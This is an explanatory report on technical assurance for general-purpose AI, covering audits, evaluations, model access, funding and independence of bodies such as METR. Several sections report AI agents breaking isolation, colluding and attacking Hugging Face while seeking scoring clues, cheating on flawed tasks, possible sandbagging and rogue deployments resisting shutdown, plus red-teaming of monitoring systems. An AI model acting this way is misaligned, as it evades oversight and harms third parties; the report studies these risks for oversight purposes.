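# Technical Assurance Bodies for General-Purpose AI: Roles, Staffing, Funding, Independence and Relations with Regulators

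## What technical assurance is, and who provides it

Technical assurance means examining a system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the findings so that people who cannot examine it themselves have grounds to trust or distrust it. Financial auditors do this for company accounts, and test laboratories do it for food and electrical goods. Since about 2023, a small number of public institutes, nonprofits and firms have been trying to do it for general-purpose AI. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) adopts the British government's definition of assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. Communication matters because tests whose results a developer keeps private may make its product safer but give outsiders nothing to rely on.

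A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. American writers often call it a "foundation model", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two terms refer to the same thing. The most capable of these models are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to one year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests, so models drop out of the category as others improve. The California report's examples from March 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, no longer qualify. The company that trains a model is its developer, and an assurance body mostly checks what developers say and do.

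### One claim, examined four ways

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Whether this is true may matter a great deal, and hardly anyone outside the company can check.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator might ask the model about growing and handling pathogens and have specialists grade the answers. Or she might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. She has to test the model's knowledge separately from its safeguards, because a model that refuses every dangerous question looks much the same as one that doesn't know the answers. Brundage and colleagues therefore include versions of the model with minimal safeguards among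 the things an assessor may need to see. Once she has a measurement, the evaluator still has to decide how large a difference between the two groups counts as "useful help", and if she finds no difference, she may have asked the wrong questions.

An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated criterion, such as a law, industry practice or the developer's own published safety policy. The auditor tries to find out whether the developer tested the version it released, whether it left out bad test results, and who approved the release. She reads logs and approval emails, interviews staff, and may run her own evaluations. She can find a serious fault even when every test result looks excellent, for instance if the developer obtained those results before a later round of training.

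Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets a standard. To certify a model's biological safety, a certifier would first need a standard that specifies which tests to run, which version of the model to test, and how much more help than a search engine the model may give. Without such a standard, the certificate would have no definite meaning. Brundage and colleagues describe standards in this area as "nascent" at the end of 2025.

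Accreditors examine the assurance body and never test the model. They check, for example, whether the body employs people who understand virology, whether it can keep hazardous results secure, and whether it has a financial stake in the developer. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits laboratories and certifiers in many industries.

People use the terms for technical assurance differently, which causes confusion. Groves and colleagues reserve "certification" for the qualifications of individual professionals, so their "certified" AI auditor is a person who has passed an examination. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models. Many people use "audit" for the entire field.

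### First, second and third parties

The developer in the example has presumably tested the model itself, which is first-party assurance. Its staff know the model better than anyone and have the logs, the computing power and the unreleased versions, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date.

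Groves and colleagues classify outside assessors by whether they have a contract with the developer. A firm that the developer hires to test for biological risk is a second party. A third party has no contract with the company under assessment; a government might appoint it, for example. They concede that the distinction is unclear in practice and that people call both kinds "independent". Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more broadly, for any outside assessor free of commercial and political influence, and one of their main models is financial auditing, where the company under audit pays the auditor. ISO's international standards use "second party" differently, typically for a customer inspecting its supplier.

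So readers can learn little from the label alone. It is more useful to know who chose the assessor and who can withhold the report. Developers had strong influence over both at the start of 2026. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information.

Assessors who know an AI system well tend not to be independent of its developer. Insiders have access to the system but lack credibility, while outsiders often have credibility but lack access. There is some evidence that outside testing is still worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that the developers then fixed before release. However, the problems that testers find don't indicate how many they miss.

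### Writing, checking and enforcing

In older industries, assurance is usually split among three kinds of bodies. One writes the requirements, another checks whether a company meets them, and a third has the legal power to act when the company does not. For the biological weapons claim, a standards body or a legislature would set the test and the threshold. An assurance body would apply them and report the result. A regulator could then fine the developer or delay the release.

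Brundage and colleagues make a similar division when they write that frontier AI safety needs standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies are following them. An assurance body supplies the evidence. If no regulator, insurer or customer acts on its report, a failing developer can carry on as before. Confirming that a developer kept its promises is also of little use if it promised next to nothing, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

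Who should do the checking is open to dispute. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, roughly as in financial auditing. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists, and to keep up with new kinds of model. They also argue that spreading oversight over several institutions limits the power of any one of them and makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They want public oversight because someone has to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish the negligent ones. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this by setting auditing standards and by inspecting and disciplining audit firms. The case for private checking is plausible, but it calls for slight caution because staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions helped write the paper, and these organisations already do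 assessment work and would have more of it under this scheme.

Writing requirements and checking them are also harder to separate in AI than the financial comparison suggests, because the written requirements are so incomplete that the checker has to supply part of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures, since otherwise they would merely confirm whatever the company had decided to measure. Similarly, California's 2026 statute on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assurance bodies that the state recognises, defines them partly by their expertise in identifying the metrics and methods for an assessment (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO will therefore help to set the tests it applies. This is probably unavoidable at the present stage of the science, but it gives the checker more discretion than a laboratory has when it applies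 a settled electrical standard.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to assure

A general-purpose model is harder to test than a kettle because the laboratory cannot know all the ways the model will be used. The model in the example also writes tax software and translates poetry, and a question about fermenting bacteria may well come from a brewer. Customers also connect the model to other software or train it further, so a finding about the model does not automatically apply to every product that contains it. Brundage and colleagues would still start with the developer, because an improvement there benefits every product downstream, and add separate checks for particular settings such as hospitals. Groves and colleagues also doubt that a single standard can support a complete assessment of an AI system.

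Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks", Brundage and colleagues estimate. They propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, and again after a major release or serious incident, while automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly. At the end of 2025, outside assessments were still one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without letting the assessors examine them again.

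The tests themselves also have faults. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and name the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation as part of the problem. Some faults make a model look more capable than it is. If the test questions were in its training data, for example, a high score may reflect memory. Others make it look safer than it is. The results of red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards on purpose, depend heavily on the attackers' skill, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform. An evaluator checking the biological weapons claim has to consider errors in both directions and can't assume they cancel out.

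Finally, much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies being assessed. They trained the models and employ many of the people who know best how to draw out what a model can do. In late 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Biological risks add another complication, because developers withhold details of how they think an attacker might use their models, for fear of instructing one. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that the public cannot check the developers' reasoning, and that an outside assessor needs both the developer's cooperation and a way to keep the details secret.

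### A short history

Outside testing of frontier models began on a small scale. In early 2023 the group that later became the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. That November the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, which they have since renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other countries also set up institutes, and an international network began work in November 2024.

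Nonprofit and commercial evaluators grew in number alongside the institutes. Apollo Research studied deception by models, and the security firm Irregular tested GPT-5's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Most of this work was voluntary, done under private contracts, and focused more on models than on companies. One exception was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and count this review among the first audits at the lowest level. But they write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in December 2025.

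In 2026 lawmakers and companies moved to strengthen outside checks on AI. On July 6, Illinois enacted a law requiring large AI companies to draw up risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, with input from industry. The article likens the regulator to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers.

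California followed on September 9 with two laws, one on IVOs and one that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois requires audits, while California regulates the auditors and doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the lack of such a requirement in its letter on the bill.

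Later in September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

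### Four ties to public authority

Some assurance bodies have no formal connection with the state, but four ways of connecting them are in use or in preparation. A government can run an institute that tests models and publishes or passes on its findings but cannot compel developers to act, as Britain and the United States do. A regulator can have technical experts attached to it, as the European Union's AI Office does with its scientific panel. The state can license or register private verifiers to do the examining, as California has chosen to do. Or the industry can pay for a body that sets rules for its members and enforces them. FINRA does this under a public regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plan for such a body without government oversight.

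## What an assurance body can be asked to do

An assurance body can test a model before release, attack the safeguards around it, check what the developer has published, audit the whole company, investigate an incident, or build tests for others to use. Each job needs different access and can fail in its own way. METR has tried all six to some extent, mostly with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has been fairly open about what it could not establish.

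### Testing a model before release

A tester gets access to an unreleased model, usually through the kind of programming interface (API) that customers use, and perhaps some background from the developer. The tester then sets the model tasks and reports how far it gets. In June 2026, METR tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one (METR, 2026). Completing a task shows only that a model can do at least that much, so testers learn about its limits from the tasks it fails. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound this way. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

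Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Testing before release can also come too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company never plans to release a model, there is no pre-release test.

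### Testing safeguards

An assurance body can be asked to test a developer's safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and systems that monitor AI agents for suspicious behaviour. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools.) The tester needs access to the safeguards as the company runs them, permission to attack them, and preferably some knowledge of how they work. She produces a list of weaknesses, which the developer can then fix. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

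Brundage and colleagues model this work on penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its computers. Good penetration testers look for unexpected faults instead of going through a checklist, and they combine several small weaknesses into a serious one. They usually stay on good terms with the company.

Testing can provide strong evidence that a safeguard is faulty but much weaker evidence that it is sound, because one person working for three weeks may miss a hole that a criminal group would find in six months. Testers should therefore report how much effort they put in and which systems they didn't test. Without this information, readers can't interpret a failure to find holes.

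### Checking published claims

Some developers now publish long reports arguing that their models pose little risk. A reviewer checks whether the conclusion of such a report follows, ideally with access to the evidence behind it. METR (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

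METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. New evidence had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and without it METR would probably have disagreed with the report. So the published argument was inadequate, even though its conclusion was right. A reviewer who could only pass or fail the report could not have expressed this.

The role's main weakness is that the developer chooses the argument and most of the evidence. Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much the starting material can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR had much more to go on when it reviewed a different section, because it also had extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks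 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party examination of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broad social changes, such as the gradual loss of human skills, because these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

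Their case for auditing companies, and not only models, rests on what they call abstraction errors. An auditor makes an abstraction error when she treats a correct finding about one part of a company as true of the whole. They identify four kinds, illustrated here with an invented developer called Calder. Calder sells a well-behaved chatbot, and an auditor has tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

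- Calder's engineers also use a stronger, unreleased model that has permission to change the company's servers. The auditor has examined only the most visible product ("portfolio blindness").
- A month after the test, Calder connects the chatbot to a search engine and loosens a filter. The model is the same, but the system around it is not ("configuration drift").
- The chatbot refuses to write a computer virus, but a customer's software splits the job into twenty innocent-looking requests. Safe parts can make an unsafe whole ("non-compositional safety").
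- Calder protects its customer accounts well and its research servers badly. A thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without any of Calder's filters ("boundary mismatch").

The last case is realistic. At least two frontier companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

To avoid such errors, they want the lead auditor to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. A large gap in the records of computing use may point to a training run that the company has not disclosed. Governance matters partly because the auditor depends on the company's documents, and she can better judge how far to trust a safety report if she knows who wrote it and what pressure they were under.

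### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can examine everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The table gives their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
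| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
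| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very little, apart from the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Calder has three more things to hide: it published only its most flattering test results, a manager skipped a step in the release procedure, and the company has secretly trained another model.

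At AAL-1, a small team spends three weeks on the chatbot. The team would notice if the chatbot wrote working attack code under standard tests, or if Calder's policies plainly contradicted its documents. It could report that three weeks of API testing found no evidence that the chatbot reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss all three secrets and would know little about the engineers' stronger model. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not be called an audit in some other fields.

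An AAL-2 team stays for months and repeats a sample of Calder's own tests, so it could discover the selective reporting. It compares the release procedure with the records of what people did, which gives it a good chance of catching the manager. It also checks that the model it is testing is the one that customers get. It will find the badly protected research servers only if they fall in its sample, and it probably won't discover the secret model.

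At AAL-3 everything is in scope, and Calder may no longer pay the auditors itself. The auditors monitor its computing use continuously and notice a large block of processor time that no declared project explains. Calder could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for readers who think it might. Several independent teams would inspect the hardware and visit at short notice, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues take this level of suspicion from arms control, and have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

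When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was feasible. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The levels are useful because auditors who use them must state what they have not checked. An AAL describes how thoroughly the auditors investigated, not how well the company performed, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. So far, the confidence attached to each level rests on expert judgement. One way to test it would be to plant known faults in a cooperative company and count how many auditors find at each level.

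### Four developers in one exercise

The closest thing to an industry-wide audit took place in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May.

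METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harm the agents could do (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed (opportunity). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change within months.

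Testing a single released model could not have supported that conclusion, which depends on what permissions the companies give their agents and who monitors them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) ranks the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. The claim is plausible, though there were few comparable assessments.

Each company received a private report and approved which of its secrets METR could publish. None had a right to approve the public report as a whole, which is an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly to keep good relations with them. The report is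 therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one developer, and a customer choosing between Google and Meta would learn very little from it.

METR ran a second exercise between August and October 2026, listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). One result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The deeper access also did not settle the question, because even people at both organisations who had seen the evidence were very unsure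 how to interpret it.

### Investigating an incident

After something has gone wrong, an investigator tries to establish what happened, why, and whether the proposed remedy will work. She needs logs and access to both the systems involved and the people who ran them. Companies have strong reasons to control this kind of inquiry, as the largest investigation so far shows.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running thousands of AI agents through hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for clues about how the exercise scored them. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess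 the models' behaviour, as described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a first-hand account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about matters such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had collaborated or concealed what they did. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026).

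The investigation's scope was narrow. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its planned remedies, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The result was closer to a first report on the facts than to a full investigation, which METR had said should trace the root causes and might take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported.

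Within those limits, the investigators seem to have learned a great deal from return visits. They first worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they complained that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. By the end, they believed they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the main message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their findings after each return visit, so a body that had stopped after the planned two days would have published a worse account.

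The investigators could not read all the records themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. They relied on AI assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers. These assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately misled them. They also could not question the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down. That model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

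Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they also worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements in drafting. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

### Building tests and the equipment to run them

All the other roles depend on methods that someone has to develop. Developing tests requires subject specialists, skilled people to try the tasks for comparison, access to strong models, and a lot of computing power. It produces tasks, scoring rules and software that other assessors can use. Shared equipment might include secure computers that let an assessor test a model without seeing the model developer's secrets or revealing the test to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's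 PySyft for this purpose, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Tests quickly lose their usefulness as models come to solve nearly all the tasks or the answers leak into their training data. A faulty test can also do more damage than a faulty audit, because the fault affects every assessor who adopts the test. ExploitGym, for example, unintentionally contained tasks that no one could solve as instructed, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat.

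### One body or several

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue for dividing this work among separate institutions. They wrote in July 2026, when the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. They would separate three functions, in both structure and funding:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
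- Infrastructure is the shared equipment for testing. AI companies would pay for it through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run it. One example pairs RAND, for its national security expertise, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights, to coordinate existing evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

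There is a strong case for keeping industry money away from specifications, because a company that helps decide how much biological knowledge counts as dangerous can get a favourable result without interfering in any test. The distinction between infrastructure and evaluation is harder to maintain. If companies pay for a shared testing tool that records only a model's final answers, evaluators who rely on it can't study the model's reasoning, however independent they are, so they would need a say in the tool's design.

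Separation also means that three new bodies would compete for many of the same experts, who are few, and would then need time to learn how to work together. Nguyen and colleagues themselves expect talent to be the scarcest resource, and suggest that the companies supply engineers to help build the infrastructure. They note that no institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

METR's record provides some evidence for keeping the people who write tests close to the people who run them. Its staff learned that they needed harder tasks when they ran out of them on Mythos 5. METR published a list of questions for incident investigations only a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, and six of the seven questions in that investigation closely matched the list. The investigators then learned within days which kinds of data such an inquiry needs. A separate organisation would have received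 these lessons later and in less detail. Brundage and colleagues point out that a body working with several companies can also carry good ideas from one to another, and they suggest keeping a lead auditor in charge and hiring specialists as subcontractors. This would ease the shortage without requiring one body to employ everyone.

But a body with many roles may end up examining its own work. On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, done in partnership with OpenAI. About two weeks later, agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR staff helped to investigate. There is no sign that the earlier evaluation distorted their findings, and Sol played a minor part. But an outsider would want to know whether that evaluation had missed a warning, and this was not among the seven questions.

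A body that takes on more roles also holds more secrets. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every leading company's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that let them run public models at its expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Moving the writing of specifications to a separate body would do little to reduce this risk, since the evaluators would still hold the most dangerous material.

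On balance, it seems best to separate the decision about what is acceptable from the work of testing, and to leave most test development with the testers. Serious incidents should be investigated by people who did not assess the model beforehand. Older industries divide the work in different ways. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared who develops the methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it when nine industries are audited. In American nuclear cybersecurity, public and private bodies all help to develop methods, and public bodies and the companies' internal auditors collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. This is a precedent for sharing method development, but the study didn't measure which arrangement works best, so it doesn't prove that AI should copy this one.

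## Access to models and the handling of findings

Assessors can judge only what a developer lets them see, and the public benefits only if assessors may report their findings. Developers have good reasons to limit both access and reporting. A competitor could copy a training method from an audit report, and a terrorist could learn from a detailed account of the information a model can produce about pathogens.

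### What each depth of access can show

Specialists usually sort access into three levels. With black-box access, an assessor sends questions to a model and reads the answers. With white-box access, the assessor can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies between the two, but its meaning varies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the internals and permission to train the model further. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, hidden instructions and records of agents' actions, but not to the model's internals. Readers of an assessment will learn more from the questions the assessor could answer than from the name of the access level.

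Anyone with an account can test whether the product on sale today will help a customer do something dangerous. One working set of instructions for a nerve agent proves that it will, but a run of refusals is much weaker evidence that it will not, partly because developers limit how many questions a user can send. If a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, an assessor who can make only 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. A run of 1,000 independent attempts without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 for the kinds of attack she tried. The safeguards can also hide how capable the model is.

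If the developer supplies a version of the model without safeguards, the assessor can test what it would do for someone who had got past the filters or stolen the weights. She can learn more if she may also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on her own examples, because this can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. A high score on this version, which nobody can buy, shows how much depends on the safeguards. To find out whether they work, she has to test the version that customers use.

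If the unrestricted model fails a test of hacking skill, it may have been unable to do the task or it may have held back, and its answers could look the same in both cases. An assessor who can read the model's chain of thought may find it planning to fail, and measurements of activity inside the network may give further clues. A chain of thought that shows no such plan is still weak evidence that the model tried, because its written reasoning may leave out what actually drove its answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

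Even complete access to a model doesn't reveal how the company uses it, or whether the company's monitoring covers all the agents running on its computers. To find out, an assessor needs documents, source code and conversations with the people who built the system. OpenAI gave this kind of access to one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, who spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing how it monitors its own agents. They read code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the weaknesses they found, including gaps that nobody outside the company could have seen. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), though it had already begun making changes during the exercise.

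Some kinds of evidence from inside a company are more convincing than others. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are often the most convincing, because their writers were usually not trying to persuade an auditor. Interviews have an advantage over written answers, which a company can polish before sending, because the interviewer can follow up an evasive reply immediately.

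An assessor can also have deep access of one kind and none of another. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face read the agents' reasoning but could not query the model mainly responsible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats a regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the model holder's cooperation to go further. A business that had built a product on the model would have its own logs, so it could start with more information than the regulator.

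### Who can take access away

Four arrangements for securing access are in use or under discussion. They differ mainly in who can end access and who controls the findings.

| Arrangement | Who can end access | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement for each release | The developer, by leaving or by not inviting the assessor back | The contract decides, and often lets the developer keep its information private |
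| Multi-year contract | Either side when it expires, or earlier on agreed terms | The assessor can publish what she already has if the contract says so |
| Condition of membership or market entry | A member, by resigning; if the market depends on it, only by giving up the market | The body keeps them, and its rules decide whether it can publish them or announce the departure |
| Statutory right | The legislature or a court | The authority keeps them, and the law decides what it may publish |

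Most access to frontier models is voluntary, and so are the American government's testing agreements with developers. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. METR allowed the four companies in its spring 2026 exercise to withdraw without any announcement, and all four stayed. But if companies with bad results tend to withdraw from such exercises unannounced, the published record will make the industry look safer than it is.

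In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems right, and the comparison with banking fails on this point because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Breaking a public promise would cause Anthropic some embarrassment, but it could end the arrangement and still formally keep at least one of its promises. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, Anthropic writes, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while replacing a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one.

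Nguyen and colleagues propose tying funding to model access for the industry-funded body that the White House was considering in July 2026. Each developer would commit to several years of both in the same agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include internal systems that the developer has not deployed. Otherwise, a developer could keep paying, and take credit for it, while giving the assessors less and less access.

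Linking funding to access could also work against the assessor. If a dispute over access stops the money too, an assessor with salaries to pay has more reason to avoid one. She would be better protected if the company still owed the remaining years' funding after ending access, or if it had paid the whole sum to a trustee at the start. She would also need the right to publish what she had already found. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss these details, and the value of the proposal depends heavily on them.

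Under Demis Hassabis's plan for the same body, developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. Losing the American market is a much stronger threat than embarrassment. But the threat does not apply to models that a company keeps for its own use, and thirty days leaves little time to examine the company itself. An audit at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, takes months.

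A statute can require developers to give access to their models, as the European Union's AI Act does by letting the European Commission demand it. The wording matters because a law can oblige a company to hire an auditor without entitling the auditor to see any particular document. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for compulsory outside assessment while the EU was still drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under their proposal, developers would have needed an assessment before deployment unless no qualified assessor could be found in a four-week search.

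Soder and Oueslati note that European law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. Their closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which subjects very large online platforms to external scrutiny every year. The profession of auditing platforms was also young when that duty began, so lawmakers need not wait for a mature supply of AI auditors, and a legal duty may help create one. The four-week exemption would be harder to police, because the developer would run the search for assessors and could offer terms that no serious assessor would accept. Soder and Oueslati want the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors. That would settle who counts as qualified, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer's offer was reasonable.

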